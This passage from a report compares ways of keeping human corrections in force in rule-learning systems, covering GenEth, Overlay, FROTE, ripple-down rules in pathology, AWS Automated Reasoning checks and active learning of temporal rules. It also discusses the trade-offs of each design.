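A more direct way to protect a corrected rule r is to add it to the background knowledge B. Cropper and colleagues note that this is easy in ILP because learned rules and background knowledge have the same form. The learner then looks for additional rules H that, together with B and r, cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. It can't rewrite r, because r is no longer part of what it is learning.

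Fixing a disjunct preserves what it accepts but not what it rejects, because extra disjuncts can only make a principle true more often. If the ethicist fixes disjunct 4, preventing speeding will remain preferable in every situation that disjunct covers, whatever else GenEth learns. But if the ethicist fixes the corrected disjunct 1, GenEth can still add a sixth disjunct that accepts the tuples the correction was meant to exclude. To keep them out, the ethicist needs to constrain the whole principle.

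Cropper and colleagues report that too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse. They describe a program called Forgetgol that both adds learned rules to its background knowledge and removes them. Such a program might remove an ethical correction unless it exempted those corrections from removal.

*Tractability of Theory Patching*, by Argamon-Engelson and Koppel, lets an expert mark each part of a rule set as open or closed to revision. Their example is a set of rules for recognising cups. Under one rule, an object is graspable if it has a handle. Under another, it is graspable if it is small, ceramic and dry. The expert doubts whether "ceramic" is necessary and marks it as open. When the program is given a small, dry cup that has no handle and isn't ceramic, it deletes "ceramic" and keeps "small" and "dry".

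The expert needs to choose carefully which parts to mark as open or closed. The expert also leaves the rule about handles open, but closes the condition "has a handle" inside it. The program can't delete that condition, but it can add others or delete the whole rule. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel point out that if every part is open, a program can discard the old rules and write new ones. GenEth works this way.

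People can also restrict which rules a program may try. Mode declarations list the conditions and conclusions that may appear in a rule, and metarules are templates for a rule's shape. Corapi and colleagues let the designer choose the mode declarations, and warn that a short list speeds up the search but may produce only a partial solution. Some programs add restrictions as they run, such as Popper, an ILP program that Cropper and colleagues describe. When Popper tries a rule set that covers a negative example, it excludes every more general rule set from the search.

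Researchers sometimes add restrictions after experts object to learned rules. *Predicting outcomes of smoking cessation interventions in novel scenarios* describes a program that learned rules about which treatments help people stop smoking. The researchers first penalised long rules and vague conditions, but domain experts found that some of the remaining rules didn't make sense. They then built constraints from an ontology, a structured list of the field's concepts and how they relate. For example, if one feature of a treatment implies another, a rule doesn't need to mention both. These rules predict outcomes rather than state norms, but an ethicist could also respond to bad rules by restricting which rules a program can learn in future.

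### When a correction contradicts a case

Suppose an ethicist has corrected disjunct 1 to require harm ≥ 0, and a colleague then enters a case that conflicts with the correction. A driver straddles the lane marking to keep slightly further from people on a wide pavement, and the verdict is that the car should take control and steer back. Taking control is 2 better on lane, 2 worse on autonomy and 1 worse on harm, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2, 0, −1). The result of running the learner again depends on how the ethicist made the correction.

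If a constraint requires harm ≥ 0 in every disjunct, no principle can cover the new case, and the task has no solution. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel have their program report failure in this situation. In their example, someone presents a cup that has no handle and is neither small nor dry. Both graspable rules exclude it, and no permitted change would include it. The task also has no solution when a rule in the background knowledge covers a negative example. In ILP without exceptions, adding rules never removes a conclusion, so if B and r imply the negative example, B, r and H imply it too, whatever H is. Failure is inconvenient, but it forces people to decide whether the rule or the verdict is wrong.

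Other learners treat contradictory examples as noise. *Automatic inference of indexing rules for MEDLINE* explains that ILP users can relax the requirements so that the rules need only cover most positive examples and reject most negative ones. *Integrative relational machine-learning for understanding drug side-effect profiles* required each rule to cover at least five positive examples but allowed it to cover one negative example, because nobody can be certain that a drug lacks a given side effect.

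Those settings suit large, unreliable datasets but would be dangerous for ethical corrections. If GenEth allowed each disjunct one negative example, disjunct 1 could cover the pedestrian case and stay unchanged. If it also required five positive examples, it couldn't learn any of its five disjuncts, since none covers more than three of the six cases. A correction often consists of one unusual case, which a learner built for noisy data is designed to ignore.

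The contradiction can also produce a new disjunct beside the corrected one. Suppose the ethicist has locked the text of disjunct 1 but left the others unconstrained, and the record contains only the six original cases and the pavement case. GenEth needs another disjunct to cover the pavement case. That disjunct must exclude the reverse of Case 1, and only lane can distinguish the two cases, so it becomes "lane ≥ 1", with no bound on harm. The corrected disjunct is still on the screen, unchanged, but it no longer has any effect because the new disjunct accepts everything the corrected one was meant to reject. Disjunct 3 also has to change, from harm ≥ 1 to harm ≥ 2, because it would otherwise favour leaving the driver in charge.

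A learner that makes as few changes as possible could undo the correction more visibly. It could cover the pavement case by lowering the bound in disjunct 1 from 0 to −1. Corapi and colleagues would count that as two operations, deleting one condition and adding another. Deleting the harm condition takes only one, so the learner would do that and restore the original fault. If the record also included the pedestrian case, deleting the condition would no longer fit every case, and the learner would have to keep some bound on harm.

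If the cyclist judgment were recorded as a case, it would have the same scores as the pavement case but the opposite verdict, so GenEth would prompt the ethicists for a new feature or a finer scale. They might decide that the cases differ in how exposed the cyclist is. This is probably the best outcome, since it makes people state their disagreement. But GenEth can detect the conflict only when both judgments are cases, because it has no way to compare a case with an edit.

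When a correction is a rule, someone has to decide how much authority it has. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) distinguishes two policies. If one person is correcting one model, the system can accept the feedback in full and change the model to fit it. If several people send feedback to the same model, the system has to balance each new rule against what the model already contains, and may modify the new rule as well. An ethicist working under the second policy should check what the system stored, since it might differ from what they wrote.

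### Trials with people

Interactive ILP dates from the 1990s. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes an early method by De Raedt and colleagues in which the program asks the user whether a learned rule is correct and looks for another if the user says no. Bergadano and colleagues' program instead asked users to invent counterexamples. Both methods rely on abilities that people lacked in the capture-the-flag experiments, where they often approved bad specifications and were no more accurate after drawing examples.

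Later systems connect the correction to a particular decision. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (2022) describes a system that uses ILP to classify product images, gives the user a reason for each classification, and feeds the user's response back into training. Its designers preferred a reason specific to the image over a description of all the learned rules. Schmid and Finzel (2020), in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, propose a similar exchange for medical decisions, in which experts' corrections constrain what an ILP program learns next.

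A recent trial shows what it is like to correct a learner that keeps changing its rules. In *SWIRL*, Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim (2025) built a tool that groups warnings about possible software bugs. A user marks warnings as interesting or uninteresting, and an ILP program proposes rules that describe the uninteresting ones, such as "in this package and calls this function". The user can also add a piece of code to the rules' vocabulary by highlighting it, or give the same verdict to every warning that a rule matches. The program relearns the rules after each response.

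Fourteen people, mostly doctoral students, each spent ten minutes with the tool and ten with a plain list of warnings. They were more confident with the tool (3.4 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), but they got through over 20% more warnings with the plain list. One participant said the time saved was offset by the time spent trying to make the program produce the rules they wanted. A small study of software warnings can't show how ethicists would fare, but an ethicist who has to find the right case to move a bound from −3 to 0 would have much the same problem.

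Yetiştiren and colleagues also simulated users who responded either to single warnings or to whole rules. When users responded to single warnings, the rules kept changing and took 17.8 interactions on average to reach the target agreement with the user's labels. When users responded to whole rules, this took 11.8 interactions and progress was smoother. Part of this advantage may come from measuring progress by the number of interactions, because a response to a whole rule labels every warning the rule matches and so gives the program more information. The advantage also depends on the user judging the whole group of warnings correctly, which is harder than judging one.

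Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, review principles for systems that people can correct. Such a system should always act on feedback, make changes easy to reverse and show the effect of each change. They found no general method that satisfied all the principles. GenEth wouldn't act on the text edit. It would act on the pedestrian case, but would change far less than the ethicist probably intended. SWIRL's users couldn't edit rules directly. Several asked to write their own rules, and Yetiştiren and colleagues leave direct editing to future work.

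## Which arrangements keep corrections in force?

An ethicist who edited GenEth's first disjunct would lose the edit at the next run, because GenEth stores cases, not edits. Other systems do store people's corrections, in several ways, but none was designed for ethical norms. Their rules predict outcomes, interpret blood tests or summarise company policies, so they are indirect evidence of how well each arrangement would protect a corrected norm.

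### Rules that sit above the model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that leaves the learned model unchanged and puts people's rules in a layer above it, called Overlay. The model can be of any kind, including one that nobody can read. A separate program generates rules that describe the model's behaviour, and people edit those rules.

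Suppose a bank lends to anyone over 30 who earns more than 50,000 and has a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on past decisions may still reject a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions. Overlay handles the change like this:

1. The user changes "age > 30" to "age > 26". Overlay stores the old rule, the new rule and a way to alter applications that fall between them.
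2. When the 28-year-old applies, Overlay finds that the application satisfies the new rule but not the old one.
3. It changes the age to 31 and gives the altered application to the model.
4. If the user's rule is a soft constraint, Overlay returns the model's verdict on the altered application. If it is a hard constraint, Overlay returns the user's verdict, whatever the model's is.

A soft constraint allows the model to reject the applicant for another reason, such as large debts. Daly and colleagues recommend hard constraints for legal requirements. A norm that protects people from injury would probably need a hard constraint too, since a soft one leaves the final decision to the model that made the mistake.

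Retraining can change the rules that describe the model, so the rule a user edited may no longer exist. Daly and colleagues want the edit to hold anyway, so Overlay also checks new applications against edits whose original rules have disappeared.

Researchers tested Overlay on four standard datasets, with a program simulating the user. Soft constraints made the model more accurate between retrainings and usually worked better than hard ones, except on noughts and crosses, where fixed rules determine the right answer. In another test, the model learned from only 2% of the data and received no further training. With hard constraints, it soon overtook a model that the researchers kept retraining on batches of ten newly labelled examples. One corrected rule can therefore help more than many corrected labels. But the simulated user took its corrections from rules that fitted between 90% and 99%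 of the data, and real users may make worse edits.

Hard constraints can also change more verdicts than the user intended. When someone narrows a rule, Overlay reverses the verdict on every case that satisfied the old rule but not the new one. Suppose an ethicist used Overlay to add harm ≥ 0 to disjunct 1, and a car could avoid a row of parked vehicles by staying in its lane, but a passenger would be bruised. Disjunct 2 favours staying in lane because it prevents collisions. Overlay would reverse that verdict, although the ethicist meant only that lane-keeping does not justify causing harm.

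### Corrections as training examples

Some of the same researchers later objected that a layer like Overlay accumulates patches until the whole system is hard to maintain. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, put the correction into the training data instead. If the user permits it, their program first relabels existing examples that contradict the user's rule. It then takes examples that satisfy the rule's conditions, creates new ones that lie between each of these and a similar example, and labels them as the rule requires. After each batch it retrains the model, and it keeps the batch only if the model's score improves.

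The score combines how often the model's output matches the user's rules where they apply and how well the model performs everywhere else. In tests on eight datasets with three learning algorithms, the synthetic examples raised the score more than relabelling alone. They helped most when the original data contained no examples that the rules covered, and still helped with 20 rules at once.

Alkan and colleagues also compared FROTE with Overlay. On two of the datasets, about breast cancer and mushrooms, the average changes in a score that runs from 0 to 1 were:

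| Method | Change in score |
|---|---|
| FROTE | +0.009 to +0.041 |
| Overlay, soft constraints | −0.017 to +0.006 |
| Overlay, hard constraints | −0.237 to −0.150 |

They generated the users' rules by altering the model's own, and they think Overlay did badly because the altered rules differed too much from what the model had learned. Overlay also gives opposite verdicts around a narrowed rule, which may have contributed to the poor results.

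FROTE's corrections survive retraining because they are part of the data, but the retrained model may follow them only approximately. The program can accept a model that still breaks the user's rule in some cases, as long as the model's combined score has improved. Alkan and colleagues also found that beyond a certain point, further examples reduce general performance more than they improve agreement with the rules. A correction about pedestrians would make such a model more likely to protect them, but would not guarantee that it always did.

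The approximation comes from the learners they used. GenEth must fit every case, so one synthetic case with the same scores as the cyclist case would put harm ≥ 0 back into disjunct 1 on every run. But the record would contain a verdict on a situation no ethicist had considered. Someone would have to mark it as derived from an edit, or later readers might give it the same weight as a real judgment.

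### Warnings about contradictory corrections

Overlay and FROTE both assume that the users' rules don't conflict. Alkan and colleagues suggest removing the overlap between two conflicting rules, asking the experts to agree, or blending the verdicts. Blending might suit a forecast, but if one expert permits an act and another forbids it, the program could label half of its new examples permitted and half forbidden.

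*An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that shows users such conflicts. It helps doctors correct a program that extracts facts from colonoscopy reports, such as whether a biopsy took place. A doctor can change the label the program gives a report or mark a phrase as evidence for a label. The tool lists all the corrections before retraining. If a doctor marks a phrase as evidence of a biopsy but labels the same report as showing none, the tool highlights both corrections in red until the doctor changes or deletes one. If a correction would undo an earlier one, the tool highlights it in yellow and lets the doctor override the earlier correction. After retraining, the tool shows every changed label in bold.

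An ethicist would need a yellow warning if a colleague's new case was about to cancel an edit. But there is little evidence that the warnings work. Four clinicians and one pilot participant tried the tool, most of them for 20 to 30 minutes, and gave it an average usability score of 70.5 out of 100. Trivedi and colleagues left the question of whether people's corrections make the program more accurate to later research. They also noticed that the clinicians were used to thinking in rules and hesitated over phrases that usually but not always indicate a biopsy.

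### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules attach each correction to the rule that failed. Compton and Jansen developed the method for large medical rule bases, including Garvan ES-1, a thyroid diagnosis system that had been in use since 1984. Its roughly 650 hand-written rules affected one another, so the experts could add only about two a day. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the rate rose to ten an hour after Compton and Jansen rebuilt the system with ripple-down rules.

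The rules form a tree in which exactly one rule decides each case. If a rule's conditions hold, the program checks that rule's exceptions and uses the rule's own conclusion only if none of them applies. If the conditions don't hold, it moves on to the next alternative.

The thyroid rules start with a default: no disorder. One exception gives diagnosis 32 if two blood measurements, T3 and FTI, are low. That rule has its own exception, which gives diagnosis 11 if a third measurement, TSH, is high. Suppose a new patient has low T3, low FTI and high TSH, but the expert says that the correct diagnosis is 15. The correction takes four steps:

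1. The program identifies the rule that gave the wrong answer, in this case the one for diagnosis 11.
2. It shows the expert the new case beside the stored case that this rule has already diagnosed correctly, and highlights the differences. For example, the record describes the new patient as sick but not the earlier one.
3. The expert chooses one or more of the differences as conditions. Here the expert chooses sickness, and the program adds the exception "if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15".
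4. The program stores the new case with the new rule, and checks it whenever somebody later adds an exception to that rule.

The new exception can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11. It can't affect the earlier patient, who wasn't sick, so the expert doesn't have to look at any other rule. If the two patients had identical records, the expert could add a new feature to tell them apart, as an ethicist using GenEth would.

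For example, suppose disjunct 1 of the driving principle were a ripple-down rule that came from Case 2, the weaving driver, and the pedestrian case proved it wrong. The two cases differ on autonomy and harm, so the ethicist could choose harm and write the exception "not preferable if harm is below 0". Given the same case, GenEth would exclude only a harm difference of −4.

The correction would also stay in force after the pavement case, in which a colleague thinks the car should steer back into its lane even though this is slightly worse at preventing harm. The ethicist's exception would apply to that case, and the program would show the colleague the pedestrian case. The colleague would then have to write a narrower exception that did not change the verdict in the pedestrian case. In GenEth, the same disagreement could create a new disjunct that made the correction useless.

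Like Overlay, the ethicist's exception would have the side effect of deciding between a passenger's bruise and a row of parked vehicles, until somebody noticed the verdict and added another exception.

### Sixteen thousand rules in a pathology laboratory

Pathologists have used ripple-down rules on a large scale. In *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), Compton, Peters and colleagues analysed logs from a laboratory where the rules produced comments on patients' test results. Experts added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, at 77 seconds per rule. That is about 340 hours of work, or 12 hours a month. People edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports.

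The logs record experts' real work over more than two years, whereas most of the other studies of correction used simulated users or a single short session. But Compton and colleagues had financial ties to the vendor. The low editing rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who overlooks a mistake in a report will not edit it.

*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses several more years of logs from the same vendor, Pacific Knowledge Systems. Experts kept adding rules for years, and could do so very quickly however large or old the rule base was. The study doesn't show whether experts in other fields would do the same. Laboratory experts have new reports to check every day, which may give them more reason to keep adding rules than ethicists would have.

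### The price of correcting case by case

In the 2006 study, two experts working in the same sub-domain ended up with 1,036 and 9,307 rules. One may have written narrower exceptions or wanted more detailed comments. The counts don't show which rule base was better, and comparing them rule by rule would be a huge task.

Ripple-down rules make corrections last, but people can no longer read the rule set as a whole. Nobody is likely to read 9,307 rules from start to finish, and a single rule means little by itself. "If the patient is sick, diagnosis 15" would be absurd as general medical advice. To understand it, a reader has to trace the path to it and find that it applies only when T3 and FTI are low, TSH is high and an earlier alternative has failed.

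People also have to wait for a wrong verdict before they can correct it. A pathologist can edit a report before a doctor acts on it, but no one reviews a car's verdict about a pedestrian before the car acts. Each correction is also local, so people may have to make the same one several times. An exception to disjunct 1 would not fix disjunct 2, which also lacks a bound on harm.

A learning program can make the rule base smaller. Gaines and Compton's program, Induct, learns ripple-down rules from recorded cases. From 9,514 thyroid cases it learned 174 rules with 478 conditions, while an expert's ripple-down rule base for the same data had 550 rules with 731 conditions. In a test on 1,514 cases that neither had used, Induct's rules were wrong 2.3% of the time and the expert's 2.8%. Induct had the advantage of analysing all the cases together, while the expert responded to one error at a time.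 But the expert could introduce new features, which Induct can't.

Gaines and Compton propose using both expert-written rules and Induct. Early on, when there are few cases, an expert writes the rules. Later, Induct can suggest a rule in less than a second, and the expert accepts or changes it. Gaines and Compton also suggest using Induct to shrink an established rule base, which is riskier for corrections. If an expert has written an exception that is broader than the case that prompted it, such as "harm below 0" for the pedestrian, Induct may drop any part that the stored cases don't require.

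### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool for maintaining logical rules extracted from documents. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that companies use these rules to check a chatbot's answers, such as those about employee benefits. A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into rules and a list of variables, such as months of service. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the answer into values for the variables. A logic program then tests whether the rules prove the answer, contradict it or do neither.

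AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (February 2026) announced links that let customers trace rules and variables back to the original text of the handbook. A "fidelity report" scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. The links and scores help a reader find mistakes in the extraction, but not mistakes in the handbook itself.

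Another report lists conflicting rules. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, one rule makes every full-time employee eligible for leave, and another makes anyone who has worked six months or less ineligible. The rules conflict over a full-time employee who has worked for three months. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that makes full-time employees eligible once they have worked more than six months.

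Merging the rules removes the conflict, but also the ban. If the chatbot now tells someone with three months' service that they qualify, it breaks no rule, because the merged rule covers only people who meet its conditions. The dispute over "unless" in robot norms was about the same point. Narrowing the first rule and keeping the second would be safer.

AWS customers can save tests, each consisting of a sample answer and the result they expect, and rerun them whenever the rules change. Until recently, if a test failed, people had to diagnose the fault and specify the repair themselves. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a program that works out the changes needed to pass the tests. The customer supplies a source document and can add instructions in English, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning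 policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. The program tries a change, simulates its effect on the saved tests and adjusts it, often several times. A person then sees the proposed changes and each test's result before and after, and the changes take effect only if that person accepts them.

AWS's own demonstration shows how a bad repair can pass a customer's tests. A chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months' service that they qualify for parental leave. One of the customer's four tests fails because a rule grants leave to anyone with at least six months' service and no rule excludes part-time staff. All four tests pass after the program deletes that rule and adds one that makes part-time employees ineligible.

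But the deleted rule also covered full-time employees. Unless another rule grants them leave, the system can no longer confirm a correct answer to a full-time employee with eight months' service. None of the four tests detected this. Limiting the old rule to full-time employees and adding the new one would have avoided the problem.

AWS advises reviewers to trust the test results more than the list of changes, so a reviewer who followed that advice would accept this repair. It also warns that a program that changes the rules to pass tests can make them diverge from the source document, and recommends comparing fidelity reports before and after a change. That comparison might reveal the missing rule. AWS gives no figures on how often reviewers catch a bad proposal. People find it hard to validate formulas even when they have no passed tests to reassure them.

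Some mistakes involve facts that the rules have no variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system might confirm the claim.

### Learning temporal rules from labelled behaviours

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes another method, which doesn't require people to read or repair formulas. A program learns rules about sequences of events from answers about whether particular sequences are acceptable. It keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with all the answers so far, then picks one as its hypothesis and compares it with another. If the two differ, the program finds a sequence that one allows and the other forbids, and submits it as the next question. Either answer eliminates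 one of the two formulas.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program's hypothesis requires only that a delivery eventually follows every pickup. The program tests this by asking about a sequence of two pickups and then a delivery. The teacher rejects the sequence, so the program eliminates the hypothesis. It finds the right rule after 16 answers.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules, with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it always found a formula equivalent to the right one for all possible sequences. It needed 16.2 answers on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in simulated environments such as a taxi service. When it considered only three rivals at a time, it often stopped too early. In the simulated environments, it then succeeded in only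 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order in which it considered the rivals.

The teacher could also give general hints, for instance that something required was missing. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to consider first. If it used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. This is a reason to let people's general remarks guide a search but not restrict it, and to treat only their verdicts on particular behaviours as binding.

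A single wrong answer eliminates the correct formula, because the program discards every formula that disagrees with any answer. If a person got one answer in 20 wrong on average, and the mistakes were independent, 56% of sessions with 16 answers would contain at least one mistake. Roy and Huang plan to study human users and unreliable answers.

The same approach could find the cases that GenEth needs. After the pedestrian case, disjunct 1 might require harm to be at least −3, −2, −1 or 0, and each bound would fit all the cases. Two questions would settle which one the ethicist wants. The first would be about a situation with a harm difference of −2, and the second about −1 or −3, depending on the answer. The ethicist would no longer have to come up with the cyclist case, although someone would still have to turn the numbers into a realistic situation.

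### Storing the reason for a correction

All of these designs except Overlay keep examples and reuse them. Ripple-down rules compare each new exception with stored cases, FROTE retrains on its synthetic examples, and AWS reruns the customer's tests. Roy and Huang's program rejects any formula that disagrees with an earlier answer. A stored example can block a change that would bring back the old mistake. If the example came from a person's judgment, it also lets people see, years later, why somebody made the correction. Overlay stores only the edited rule, so a later user can see that somebody changed an age limit but not which applicant prompted the change.

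The designs differ most in what they do when a later verdict contradicts the correction.

| Design | What it stores | When a later verdict contradicts the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | The old and new rules | It assumes this doesn't happen |
| FROTE | Synthetic examples | People resolve the conflict first, or the verdicts are blended |
| Clinical-text tool | A list of corrections | The user sees a red or yellow warning |
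| Ripple-down rules | The exception and its case | The expert has to name a difference between the two cases |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Rules and tests | A saved test fails, if one covers the point |
| Labelled behaviours | Every sequence and answer | No formula fits if the sequences are identical |

Stored examples can also preserve a norm that people have abandoned. Suppose a company cuts the service required for parental leave from 12 months to six but keeps an old test in which the system must reject an employee with eight months' service. The correct rules will now fail that test, and a program that rewrites rules until every test passes might restore the 12-month limit.

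Medical cases go out of date too. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases, spanning about ten years, into eight consecutive groups. Rules that Induct learned from the first group misclassified 4.3% of the second group and 14.1% of the fifth. The hospital had changed its procedures in the meantime. People who maintain a rule set therefore need a way to retire old cases and to see which rules depended on them.
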